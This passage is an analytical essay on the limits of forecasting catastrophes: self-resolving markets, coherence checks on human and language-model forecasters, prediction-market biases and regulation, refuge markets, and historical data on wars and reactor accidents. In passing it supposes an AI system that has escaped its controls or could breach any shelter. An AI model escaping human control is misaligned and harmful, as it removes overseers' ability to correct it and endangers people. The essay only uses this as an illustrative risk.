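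A self-resolving market can make a shared error worse. If three forecasters each have independent alarming evidence like Alice's, the estimate should rise from 10% to 88%. If all three have read the same alarming article, it should rise only to 31%. In the second case, a final forecaster who treats the reports as independent will still say 88%, and the market will pay the others for moving the estimate toward that figure.

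The Covid teams' forecasts show this problem. Their median forecast was 280,000 US deaths in 2020, and the reported number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Someone who had correctly forecast 379,000 deaths for 2020 would have missed the other team's median by about 100,000 and lost most of her bonus to people who were wrong. The teams could still be right about which policies would save the most lives, but their agreement doesn't establish that. When Karger and colleagues pooled the two teams' forecasts, a three-week stay-at-home order came out as the best single policy, while several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that their order was considerably stricter than many of the requirements and recommendations US authorities issued.

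Surprises in AI would have caused the same problem. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI later achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad. Under reciprocal scoring against the superforecasters' median, a forecaster who said 80% would have scored far worse than one who said zero.

In their 2022 proposals, Karger and colleagues concede that scoring forecasters on how well they predict opinions is less reliable than scoring them on outcomes. They call opinion-based scores a "silver standard" to be treated warily, and would trust such a score only if using it made forecasts less erratic, less biased or better at predicting things that can be checked. They suggest asking forecasters to predict both the outcome and the other team's median forecast on every long-run question. The teams would then get feedback within days, and researchers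 could compare the two scores whenever an outcome became known.

Reciprocal scoring is worth using where the alternative is no score at all, since the control group in the 2021 experiment did worse than both groups with an incentive to be accurate. This evidence does much less to resolve the problem of shared error. Two weeks of Covid data or a month of oil prices can show that forecasters work harder when they are scored, but those tests would not reveal a mistake that everyone makes about the year 2100.

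Disagreement between forecasts is easier to interpret than agreement. If two independent teams give 0.1% and 5% for the same event, at least one must be badly wrong or lack important evidence. Teams that both give 0.1% may both be wrong.

### Who understood the other side?

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also predicted one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in its announcement of the results that the people who predicted others' forecasts most accurately gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues also report in a 2025 article that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk.

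The low forecasters' accuracy about their opponents' views could be a reason to think their estimates are more likely to be right, though it doesn't establish that. People who judge their opponents' views accurately may have listened to those opponents more carefully and weighed the other evidence more carefully too. Someone who wrongly thinks that most informed people share her fears has less reason to doubt them, and might lower her own forecast if she corrected that mistake.

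But the pattern could appear even if the proponents were right about AI. People tend to treat their own opinions as a guide to other people's, and Prelec's method relies on this. Suppose the median forecast of extinction from AI is 3%, and everyone's guess at the median is halfway between 3% and their own forecast. A person who believes 3% guesses exactly right. Someone who believes 30% guesses 16.5%, which is 13.5 points too high, while someone who believes the risk is zero guesses 1.5%, which is only 1.5 points too low. Measured in percentage points, people with high estimates can misjudge the group by far more, whatever the true risk is.

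The correct answer also depended on who was in the group. According to a comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the dropouts had stayed and held different views, the median and the ranking of people by how well they predicted it would have changed, even though the true risk of extinction would have been the same.

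Another reader of the announcement pointed out that several forecasters and groups with excellent recent records give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that these cases might have stood out because they fit the reader's existing view. Still, they are a reminder that predicting opinions and predicting events are different skills.

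The institute collected the predictions partly to find out whether they are an early sign of reliable long-range forecasts. It can test this on the tournament's questions for 2030 and 2050. Until then, the finding about the proponents mainly shows that they were wrong about other people's forecasts.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

We can tell that a forecaster has made a mistake if her probabilities contradict each other. Suppose she gives a 3% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and a 2% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by then. Every AI catastrophe is a catastrophe, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The same is true if she gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 and an 8% chance by 2100.

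A forecaster's conditional forecasts must also be consistent with her overall forecast. If she gives a 50% chance that countries will sign a treaty on AI, a 1% chance of catastrophe if they do and a 3% chance if they don't, her overall chance of catastrophe has to be 2%. If she says 4%, she has contradicted herself, and we can tell before we know whether the treaty will be signed or a catastrophe will happen.

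A bettor could exploit the forecaster who said 3% and 2%. He sells her a contract for three cents that pays a dollar if AI causes a catastrophe, and buys one from her for two cents that pays a dollar after any catastrophe. This puts him a cent ahead. If AI causes a catastrophe, the two payments cancel. If something else does, he collects a dollar. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees someone a loss a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) explain in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that a Dutch book can be constructed against a person's probabilities exactly when those probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

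Incoherent forecasts also get a worse Brier score than some coherent alternative, whatever happens. In an example from Filbry and colleagues, someone gives 60% and 50% to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. If she had said 55% and 45%, her total Brier penalty would have been 0.005 lower whichever outcome occurred. But this doesn't show which of her numbers was further from the truth.

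A forecaster can be coherent without knowing anything. Someone who gives every kind of catastrophe a 0% chance is coherent, and so is someone who says that an AI catastrophe is certain by next year. Alice's 1% and Bob's 5% for the same disaster can each belong to a coherent set of forecasts. A coherence test can therefore expose a bad forecaster, but it can't show which of two careful forecasters is more accurate when they disagree.

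A coherence check can also wrongly fail a group whose members are each coherent. Suppose that only AI and pandemics can cause a catastrophe, and never both. One forecaster gives 3% to AI and 0% to pandemics, another gives 0% and 3%, and a third gives 1% to each. Their totals are 3%, 3% and 2%, so each forecaster is coherent. But the group's median is 1% for AI, 1% for pandemics and 3% for the total, even though 1% and 1% add up to 2%. Checking a survey for coherence therefore requires the individual answers.

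### Checking AI forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models against ten rules of coherence. One rule is that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and another is that rewording a question must not change the answer. They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it.

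Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores on questions that had resolved. For some rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, while other rules gave little indication of accuracy. This suggests coherence could be an early sign of skill. However, a more capable model might be better at both arithmetic and forecasting, in which case making a model coherent would not make it accurate.

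Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers until they were consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency rules that the system enforced, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate. Consistency seems to indicate good forecasting only when the forecasts haven't been adjusted to produce it. The group has also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which should show whether consistency still correlates with accuracy for newer models and longer periods.

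Later tests found many incoherent forecasts. In one example from Kotawala (2026), four outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, received probabilities of 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%, which add up to 250%. Kotawala tested four mid-tier models on 1,876 groups of related questions and found contradictions in 33% to 94% of the groups. Giving the models more information, telling them that the probabilities had to add up, and asking another model to combine the answers all failed or made matters worse. Correcting the probabilities mathematically helped bettors who would otherwise have taken the forecasts at face value, but it gave almost no benefit to bettors who made the probabilities add up themselves.

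Filbry and colleagues found that the consistency of a model's forecasts depends heavily on whether it can see its earlier answers. They gave three models 30 sets of related questions about future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, most models broke each consistency rule more than half the time. When they asked a whole set in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in three of the 30 sets and Gemma 4 in one.

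A model could get these better results without having settled beliefs. Once it has answered 3%, it can use that answer to keep the next one at least as high, as consistency requires, whether or not 3% was a sensible number. People can do the same when a survey puts all its questions on one page. Separate chats are a harder test and are closer to how a government might use such a system, with different officials asking about different risks on different days.

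Small probabilities need a stricter test than the usual one. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the bettor's guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which is about what he could make from someone who gave an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. Suppose a model gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance of happening in one chat and a 99% chance of not happening in another. By their formula the profit is 0.0047, so the model passes. But its two answers imply risks of 0.1% and 1%, a tenfold difference, which is a larger ratio than the one between superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction from AI.

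## Can prediction markets price a catastrophe?

A prediction market price should be more trustworthy than a survey answer, because a trader who thinks everyone else has made the same mistake can profit by betting against them. For catastrophes, though, the price can be far above or far below the probability that traders assign to the event.

Suppose a "yes" contract pays one dollar if some disaster happens this year, and a "no" contract pays one dollar if it doesn't. Bob thinks the disaster has a 5% chance of happening, so he expects a "yes" contract to pay five cents on average and would buy one for three. Alice thinks the chance is 1%, so she expects a "no" contract to pay 99 cents on average and would buy one for 97. Each purchase moves the price towards the buyer's belief until demand for the two contracts balances.

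How close that price is to the average belief depends on how much people bet. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) summarises the theory. If traders choose stakes that maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, and their beliefs are spread symmetrically, the price equals the average belief. If they instead put all their money on the side they prefer, as in a model by Manski, the average belief behind a price of p can be anywhere from p² to 2p − p². At a price of three cents, that range is 0.09% to 5.9%.

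### A bet that nobody can collect

A "yes" contract on human extinction is worthless even to a trader who is sure extinction is coming, because nobody will be left to pay her. Its price can therefore fall to zero however likely traders think extinction is.

A lesser catastrophe would leave survivors, but their money might buy very little. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson warns that a large disruption can reduce productivity out of proportion to its size. Suppose Bob still gives the catastrophe a 5% chance, but thinks a dollar after it would be worth a tenth of what it is worth now. He should then pay at most about half a cent for "yes".

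The effect reverses if the disaster leaves shops and banks working but makes people poorer. An extra dollar then matters more, so "yes" works like insurance. If Bob thinks a dollar will be worth twice as much to him afterwards, he should be willing to pay up to 9.5 cents. A contract on "an AI catastrophe" could cover both kinds of outcome, so an observer couldn't tell whether to correct its price up or down.

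### Why "yes" can cost 32 cents

Forgone interest can keep the price of "yes" too high. Suppose an exchange makes traders pay for contracts upfront and pays no interest before the contracts settle. A "no" contract on a catastrophe within ten years then pays at most one dollar, ten years from now. Bonds that pay 4% a year turn 67.6 cents into a dollar in the same time (1/1.04¹⁰ ≈ 0.676), so even a trader who is certain there will be no catastrophe does better with bonds if "no" costs more than about 68 cents. "Yes" can therefore trade at 32 cents even when the event is nearly impossible.

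The same calculation gives about 4 cents for a one-year contract and more than 94 cents for a contract that runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100.

These figures are upper limits. Buyers of "yes" also forgo interest on their money, so nobody would pay 32 cents for a nearly impossible event unless they overestimated the risk or hoped to sell at a higher price. But up to these limits, nobody can profit from correcting an inflated price by buying "no" and holding it. If all traders agreed that the ten-year risk was 1%, they would pay at most 0.7 cents for "yes" and 67 cents for "no", and the last traded price for "yes" could remain anywhere between 0.7 and 33 cents. If they agreed on 5%, the range would be 3.4 to 36 cents, so a price of 20 cents is compatible with either estimate.

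Real markets provide some evidence for this effect. Bürgi and colleagues report that Page and Clemen found in 2013 that prices for unlikely events on the InTrade exchange were too high when contracts had a long time to run, but not when they were close to closing. Page and Clemen showed that traders could produce this pattern by discounting future payouts.

An exchange can remove the upper limit by paying interest on traders' stakes at the bond rate. Someone who is sure that no catastrophe will happen then gains by buying "no" at 99 cents, because she earns the interest plus one cent. If the exchange pays 3% while bonds pay 4%, she gains only if she buys "no" at 88 cents or less, so "yes" can still trade at 12 cents.

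However, interest doesn't help with an extinction contract, because nobody could collect on a "yes" bet. It would let sceptics push the price of "yes" down to zero, and people who put the risk at 10% would have no reason to push it back up. A price of zero would be no more informative than 32 cents, though it might look more sensible.

### What cheap contracts are worth

Records from large exchanges show how well low prices match how often events happen when traders can expect to collect their winnings. Bürgi and colleagues studied Kalshi, a US exchange that has had a federal licence since 2020. They collected 313,972 prices for 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, all from the last ten days before a market closed. Events with higher prices happened more often, but buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. At that rate, an event priced at five cents would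 happen only about 2% of the time. Buyers who paid more than 50 cents made small gains.

Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias, and have found it in many betting markets. On Kalshi, it affected both "takers", who accept offers that others have posted, and "makers", who post them. Across all prices, takers lost 31% on average and makers lost 10%. The bias appeared even in the most heavily traded fifth of contracts, although it may have weakened in 2025. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced it in a model where traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Whelan shows in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* that fees alone can also produce a form of it.

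*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle as "no". A market on whether a catastrophe will happen this year is presumably of this kind.

Results from Polymarket, another large exchange, suggest that no single correction, such as multiplying every low price by 0.4, would remove the bias. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses records of 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. It leaves out buyers who traded mainly with a few other accounts, a possible sign of fake trades. The table shows the average return on contracts that cost less than 10 cents, for each choice of what to weight equally.

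| Equal weight for | Average return below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% (the 95% interval includes zero) |
| Each contract | −6.3% |
| Each event | +4.1% |

The average return per event can be positive while the average return per contract is negative, because one event may have many contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Suppose one event has nine cheap contracts that lose 20% on average, and another has a single cheap contract that gains 30%. The average return is −15% per contract but +5% per event. On Polymarket, long shots tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts and in events on which people spent the most.

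The results also varied by subject. Buyers of cheap contracts lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but made money in sports. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that a single calibration curve for a whole exchange can hide differences between subjects and between near and distant events. A question about extinction by 2100 differs from nearly all the questions in these records in both subject and time horizon.

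Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested whether the cost of tying up money explains the long-shot bias. In some Polymarket events, traders can use the same collateral for several mutually exclusive outcomes, so betting against a long shot takes less cash. If tied-up cash were the main cause, buyers of long shots should have lost less in those events, but they didn't. The bias therefore seems at least partly separate from the interest problem, and both could raise the price of the same contract.

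The minimum price is a further problem for very small probabilities. Kalshi's prices in the study were whole cents from 1 to 99, so a trader who believed the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI would have faced the same one-cent minimum as one who believed the public's 1 in 30 million.

### Who could move the price?

Many of these markets are small. The median Kalshi contract attracted $8,982 in total, counting both sides. Bürgi and colleagues show the offers in one market on US inflation, six days before the figure came out. The advertised price of "yes" was 32 cents, but only $33.60 worth was available at that price, and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. Anyone with about $3,400 could have bought everything offered at those two prices and raised the advertised price.

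An AI company facing expensive new rules could easily spend that much to make a catastrophe look less likely, and a campaigner could do the opposite. In most markets, other traders would profit by reversing the change. But in a ten-year market without interest, a manipulated price could last, because a trader gains nothing by buying "no" to bring "yes" down from 30 cents. If the contract is on extinction, nobody gains by raising the price from zero either.

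People with inside knowledge could also trade. An engineer who knew that an AI system had escaped its controls might buy "yes", which would make the price more accurate. But she would then profit if the disaster happened, so she would have less reason to prevent it.

Traders also have to guess how the exchange will settle the contract. Suppose an attacker uses a chatbot to plan an attack that kills thousands of people. Some traders would call this an AI catastrophe, and others would blame only the attacker. If the chance of such an attack is 2% and the chance that the exchange then counts it as an AI catastrophe is 50%, a contract that pays one dollar is worth one cent. An observer who reads that price as a 1% chance of an attack will underestimate the danger by half.

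### Contracts on war and nuclear weapons

In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, Polymarket removed a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) says that people had traded at least $650,000 on it, while the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) puts the figure at nearly $850,000. Critics had warned that people with secret military information could profit from such markets. *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the exchange also removed its market on the pilots in April.

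Polymarket had offered nuclear contracts before. According to AlienWP's *Polymarket pulls nuclear war betting markets after backlash*, the price of "yes" reached 19 cents on a 2023 contract and was near 12 cents on a 2025 one, and every contract settled as "no". The interest traders could have earned elsewhere doesn't fully explain such prices. If the 2025 contract had a year to run, a buyer of "no" at 88 cents would have expected to earn more than 4% bonds paid unless she put the risk above about 8.5%. The buyers of "yes" may have thought the risk was that high, or the price may have reflected the long-shot bias.

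Researchers have few market prices for catastrophes to study, and Polymarket's removal of its March contract on a nuclear detonation left them with fewer. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* notes that Polymarket left no record of the contract on its site, although many older bets remain there.

Under a 2010 provision of US law, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, can block these contracts but doesn't have to. The provision, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, covers contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming, crime or something similar, and the CFTC must find a contract contrary to the public interest before blocking it. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, wanted to stop markets that would let people "profit from devastating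 events".

In June 2026 the CFTC (2026) proposed judging whether a contract involves one of these activities by the event that settles it. A contract on whether Iran starts a war in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but one on how much oil passes through the strait doesn't, even though a war would change the amount. If an act of war or terrorism is one of several events that could settle a contract as "yes", the contract counts as involving that activity unless its terms exclude such acts.

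The CFTC's proposal replaced a broad prohibition with case-by-case review (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations*, 2026). But the agency hinted that it would reject most contracts on war, assassination and terrorism, according to the Washington Examiner's *War, high school football, and refs*. It approved a final rule on 4 December 2026 (The Block, *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule*, 2026). Contracts that fall under the rule face a 90-day review (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff has said he will push Congress to strike the rule down (Hindustan Times, *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*).

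The 2010 provision doesn't mention AI. Under the June test, a contract on deaths caused by AI would probably involve war or crime, since a military or a criminal could use AI to kill people. An exchange might avoid this by limiting the contract to accidents, but the contract's price would then leave out the risk of deliberate misuse, which a government would also want to know about.

Natural disasters aren't on the list either. Pietruska, in *Catastrophe markets*, describes contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket about hurricanes and a "megaquake".

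### Betting on something else

One remedy is to trade contracts on precursors, the less severe and more frequent events on the path to a catastrophe. A contract might pay out if an AI system causes a day-long power cut this year. It would settle soon, and the winners could spend their money. But, as with the laboratory trial of chatbots, the link to a catastrophe would remain a guess. The market price might imply a 30% chance of such a power cut. The risk of catastrophe by that route would then be 0.3% if one power cut in 100 led to catastrophe, and 0.003% if one in 10,000 did.

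Two people can also bet on extinction through a loan. A sceptic gives a believer $100 now, and the believer promises to repay $200 in ten years if humanity is still here. Bonds would turn $100 into $148 in that time, so the sceptic earns more on average by lending if the risk of extinction is below 26%. The believer gets to spend the money before any extinction happens. But for a risk of 1%, the fair repayment is only about $1.50 more than the bonds would pay. The sceptic would probably want more than that just to cover the chance that the believer won't repay, so we could learn little about such a small risk from the loan's terms.

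Hanson proposes trading something that keeps its value until shortly before the catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a shelter in a mine with years of food and power, which opens every six months for supplies and new residents. It houses 40 expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, 10 technicians and 30 amateurs. A ticket gives its owner one of the amateur places for a set period. Organisers would auction tickets years in advance, and owners could then trade them. If the danger grew, the price would rise, and an owner could sell at a profit before any disaster.

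Suppose a buyer would pay the equivalent of $5 million to avoid certain death, and thinks a place in the shelter would raise her chance of surviving a disaster by 50 percentage points. If the chance of a disaster during her stay is 0.1%, the protection is worth $2,500 to her, and if the chance is 0.2%, it is worth $5,000. But a buyer ten times richer might pay $25,000 when the chance is only 0.1%, so an observer can't infer the probability from the price alone.

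Hanson would therefore also sell tickets to a matching resort, which offers no protection. *Compare Refuge, Resort* suggests that a subsidised market maker could exchange one kind of ticket for the other. Changes in interest rates and wealth should affect both prices, so their ratio would be a better guide to the danger. Hanson would also sell tickets that are valid only if a certain event happens first, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. Their prices could show how dangerous traders thought that event would be.

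A resort ticket doesn't guarantee a place in the shelter, because its owner might not arrive in time or the managers might refuse to let her in. One reader of *Refuge Markets* objected that in a real crisis the people in power would confiscate the tickets. *Bets on an Extreme Future* adds that the method works only for disasters that a shelter can protect against. If traders feared an AI system that could find and enter any shelter, even a high risk of extinction wouldn't raise the price of a ticket. Ticket sales also wouldn't cover the cost of the shelter, so someone would have to subsidise it for the sake of the information and the extra chance that humanity survives.

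*Futarchy xrisks and near misses* accepts that refuge tickets might partly solve the payout problem, but argues that people's irrationality about such risks is a bigger problem, which markets can do little to correct. A trader who pays two cents every year for protection against a 0.1% risk loses only 1.9 cents a year on average, so she could keep making this mistake all her life without losing much.

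*Bets on an Extreme Future* proposes betting on how people will bet later, when the event is closer and they should know more. For example, a contract could pay in 2031 according to that year's price of a bet on a catastrophe by 2100. Winners could collect within a few years, but they would be paid for predicting opinions, as in a self-resolving market.

Play-money platforms avoid some of the financial problems, since nobody has to give up interest on real savings to bet on 2100. They can also host more unusual questions. In Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign*, traders predict how likely an expert looking back after 2100 would judge survival to have been in January 2024. The expert is supposed to ignore the fact that humanity survived, which would otherwise make the risk look too low. But traders have less reason to research a question when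 they can't win real money, and play money, like real money, would be useless to them after extinction.

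## Can history show what institutions do to rare catastrophes?

A government can learn what people believe about a risk from market prices, as it can from surveys. History could be a more direct guide, because a researcher can count the catastrophes that happened with and without an institution, but she would need a very long history.

### How many years under each regime?

Suppose again that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% under regime A and 0.5% under regime B, and that a country has adopted B. An observer wants to know whether the risk has halved. Each year without a catastrophe multiplies her odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.00505. If she starts from even odds, she needs log(10)/log(1.00505) ≈ 457 such years to reach 10 to 1.

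She would need luck to see that many. Even if B works, there is only a 10% chance of 457 years without a catastrophe. Each catastrophe would halve the odds and cancel about 138 quiet years. (The 1,900 years given earlier for comparing these two forecasts is the average wait for odds of 20 to 1, including the catastrophes along the way.)

That calculation also assumes she knows the risk under A. If she doesn't, she has to measure it too. Suppose she observes n years under each regime and compares the two observed rates, a and b. The standard error of the difference is the square root of

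[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / n.

By the usual standard, the difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that test, which researchers call 80% power, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)².

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.005, this is 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 years under each regime. She should expect about 47 catastrophes under A and 23 under B. Those counts stay nearly the same however small the risks are, so with risks of 0.1% and 0.05% she would need about 47,000 years under each.

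The required years of observation can come from many countries at once. If 100 countries had regime A and 100 had regime B, and their risks were independent, 47 years would be enough. This might work for accidents that stay within one country, but not for a world war or an escaped AI system, which could affect every country at once.

### The long peace

Wars are frequent enough that this method might work. Since 1945, states have fought relatively few large wars with each other, a pattern known as the long peace. Some scholars credit international organisations, along with alliances, trade and the spread of democracy. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) asked whether the pattern could be due to chance.

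He used the Correlates of War data, which list 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and counted a war as large if at least 26,625 people died in battle. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. So the rate roughly halved, as in the two-regime example, but it started at about 16% a year instead of 1%.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests whether the long postwar peace could be due to chance. Clauset kept the years in which the 95 wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from all the recorded sizes, so that the chance of a large war never changed. In 62% of these simulated histories, some stretch of 64 years had five or fewer large wars. He estimates that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to differ significantly from chance. Even if no large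 war happened anywhere after 2003, it would reach that point only a few decades sooner. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset says that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten the wait somewhat.

The 62% figure covers quiet stretches that start in any year, but someone who credits institutions founded around 1945 has a particular period in mind. If the 24 large wars had been equally likely to start in any of the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer starting in the last 64 would be about 10%. That is more suggestive of a real change than 62% is, although scholars chose this period partly because they had noticed how peaceful it was.

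The size of the fall is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the later rate divided by the earlier one runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. By the formula above, a researcher would need about 230 years of data on each side of 1940 to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving, and Clauset had 117 years before and 64 after. He concludes that any change in the underlying risk cannot have been dramatic. But his data are compatible with a halving in the number of large wars, which would be a major achievement for any policy.

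### A longer list of wars

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object in *After the Hemoclysm* that, for the 19th and early 20th centuries, the Correlates of War list includes a war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. The list therefore has no wars in South Asia or Sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, which makes that century look more peaceful than it was.

Spagat and colleagues used Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that includes civil wars between regular armies. They calculated how many wars to expect after 1950 if the earlier rate had continued. The last row of the table comes from applying their method to their counts of the largest wars.

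| Soldiers killed in battle | Wars expected, 1951–2011 | Actual wars | Chance of so few if the rate was unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 500 | 82 | 49 | under 0.01% |
| More than 4,178 (the median) | 40 | 28 | about 3% |
| More than 100,000 | 4 | 4 | about 60% |

There is strong evidence that wars in general became less frequent, but no sign of a decline in the wars closest to a catastrophe. The risk of such wars may still have fallen. Four were expected, so the decline would have been statistically significant only if none had occurred. If the true rate had halved, the chance of seeing none would have been only 13%. Spagat and colleagues make a similar point about smaller wars. Even for wars above the median size, a test on 61 years of data has less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% fall.

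The evidence of decline is stronger when a war's size is measured by its deaths as a share of world population. By that measure, the decline is statistically significant even for wars equivalent to about 200,000 battle deaths today. Clauset objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Spagat and colleagues compare the adjustment to a homicide rate, which measures a resident's risk. Both measures are reasonable, but for different questions. Population growth alone can lower deaths as a share of population, and that isn't evidence that institutions prevented wars.

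Even a clear decline in war wouldn't be enough to identify its cause. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change in the distribution of battle deaths. Mathematicians at York found another shift towards peace in the early 1990s, and one of them suggested that United Nations (UN) peacekeeping might explain it (University of York, *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent*, 2020).

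Spagat and colleagues attribute the change around 1950 mainly to the Korean War, from which both sides learned how dangerous it was to overturn the status quo by force. They say peacekeeping helped reduce violence later, as did the end of most colonial rule, more humane ways of fighting and the end of the Cold War. The UN and nuclear weapons both date from 1945, so a researcher who compares the years before and after the UN's founding is measuring the effects of both.

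### What treaties achieve when results can be counted

Most treaties deal with frequent events, so researchers have much more evidence about these treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed this evidence over ten years in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. Only about 82 of those reported results in enough detail to combine, according to an interview with one of the researchers in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*.

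Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, shipping and security mostly did not. The treaties that worked seem to have done so more by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour than through long legal processes.

Hoffman and colleagues found only one design choice that might make the less successful kinds of treaty work better, which was including a means of enforcement. Poirier and Hoffman give policymakers the same advice in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The evidence comes from comparing treaties with and without enforcement, but governments may be more willing to accept penalties for breaking rules they already intend to keep. Enforcement might therefore do less for a treaty that its members would like to evade.

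The review gives good reason to doubt that a treaty on AI would work simply because countries had signed it, but it doesn't estimate how much any treaty reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Researchers who measure pollution every year in 150 countries have 3,000 observations after 20 years. For a catastrophe that would affect the whole world, they would have 20, one for each year, and probably no catastrophe in any of them. Compliance wouldn't show how much a treaty reduces the risk either, because countries might all obey a limit on the size of AI systems and a catastrophe could still come from a smaller system that the treaty didn't cover.

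### Reactor accidents and near misses

Nuclear engineers calculate how often a reactor's core should suffer serious damage, and the world's reactors have run long enough for a rough check. In 1975 a US government study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies about one core melt. The three best-known accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted.

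If the study's rate were right for every reactor, the chance of at least three accidents would be about 8%. Counting accidents is fairer than counting melted cores, because a single tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors. Treating those meltdowns as independent would put the chance of at least five melted cores at only 0.4%. The 8% figure is weak evidence that the prediction was too low. It is even weaker evidence against the 1975 study itself, which covered American reactors and not Chernobyl's very different design.

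Reactor accidents are far too rare to show what a reform achieved. At three accidents per 20,000 reactor-years, the 47 needed under the old rules would take about 310,000 reactor-years. The roughly 440 reactors in operation would need about 700 years to accumulate that many, and another 700 under the new rules.

Regulators therefore count precursors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close each one came to causing an accident. Its analysts calculate either the probability of core damage given the event or how much the event increased that probability, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page.

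Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside electricity and one of its backup generators fails to start. The core survives, but analysts estimate that the remaining equipment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so they give the event a conditional core damage probability of 0.001. If a pump turns out to have been broken for a month, they estimate how much this raised the chance of core damage during that month.

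Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). NRC staff screened out 141 of them and analysed the other 24. A year of such reports provides far more information than the fact that no accident happened that year. However, a model is used to estimate how likely a precursor was to lead to an accident, and nobody can fully check that model without more accidents. If the model wrongly treats an event as harmless, the event will not count as a precursor.

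The most serious precursors were more common in the 1970s than they have been since 2000, but it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to reforms. The NRC imposed new requirements on all US plants after Three Mile Island, so no plants remained under the old rules for comparison. Operators also gained experience, and the rules on which events they must report changed in the 1980s. The trends in Hunter's report cover only 2015 to 2024, long after those reforms.

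A reform can also reduce precursors without reducing catastrophes. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war* repeats a study of how economic dependence affects military disputes between countries, but with wars as the outcome. It finds no effect, and cites earlier work by Kim in which economic ties were linked to disputes but did not reduce the risk of war. Wars are rarer than disputes, so a real effect would be harder to detect. Still, a government can't assume that halving precursors will halve catastrophes.

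### Institutions follow scares

The NRC's precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Governments often create institutions soon after accidents, which makes the institutions look more effective than they are.

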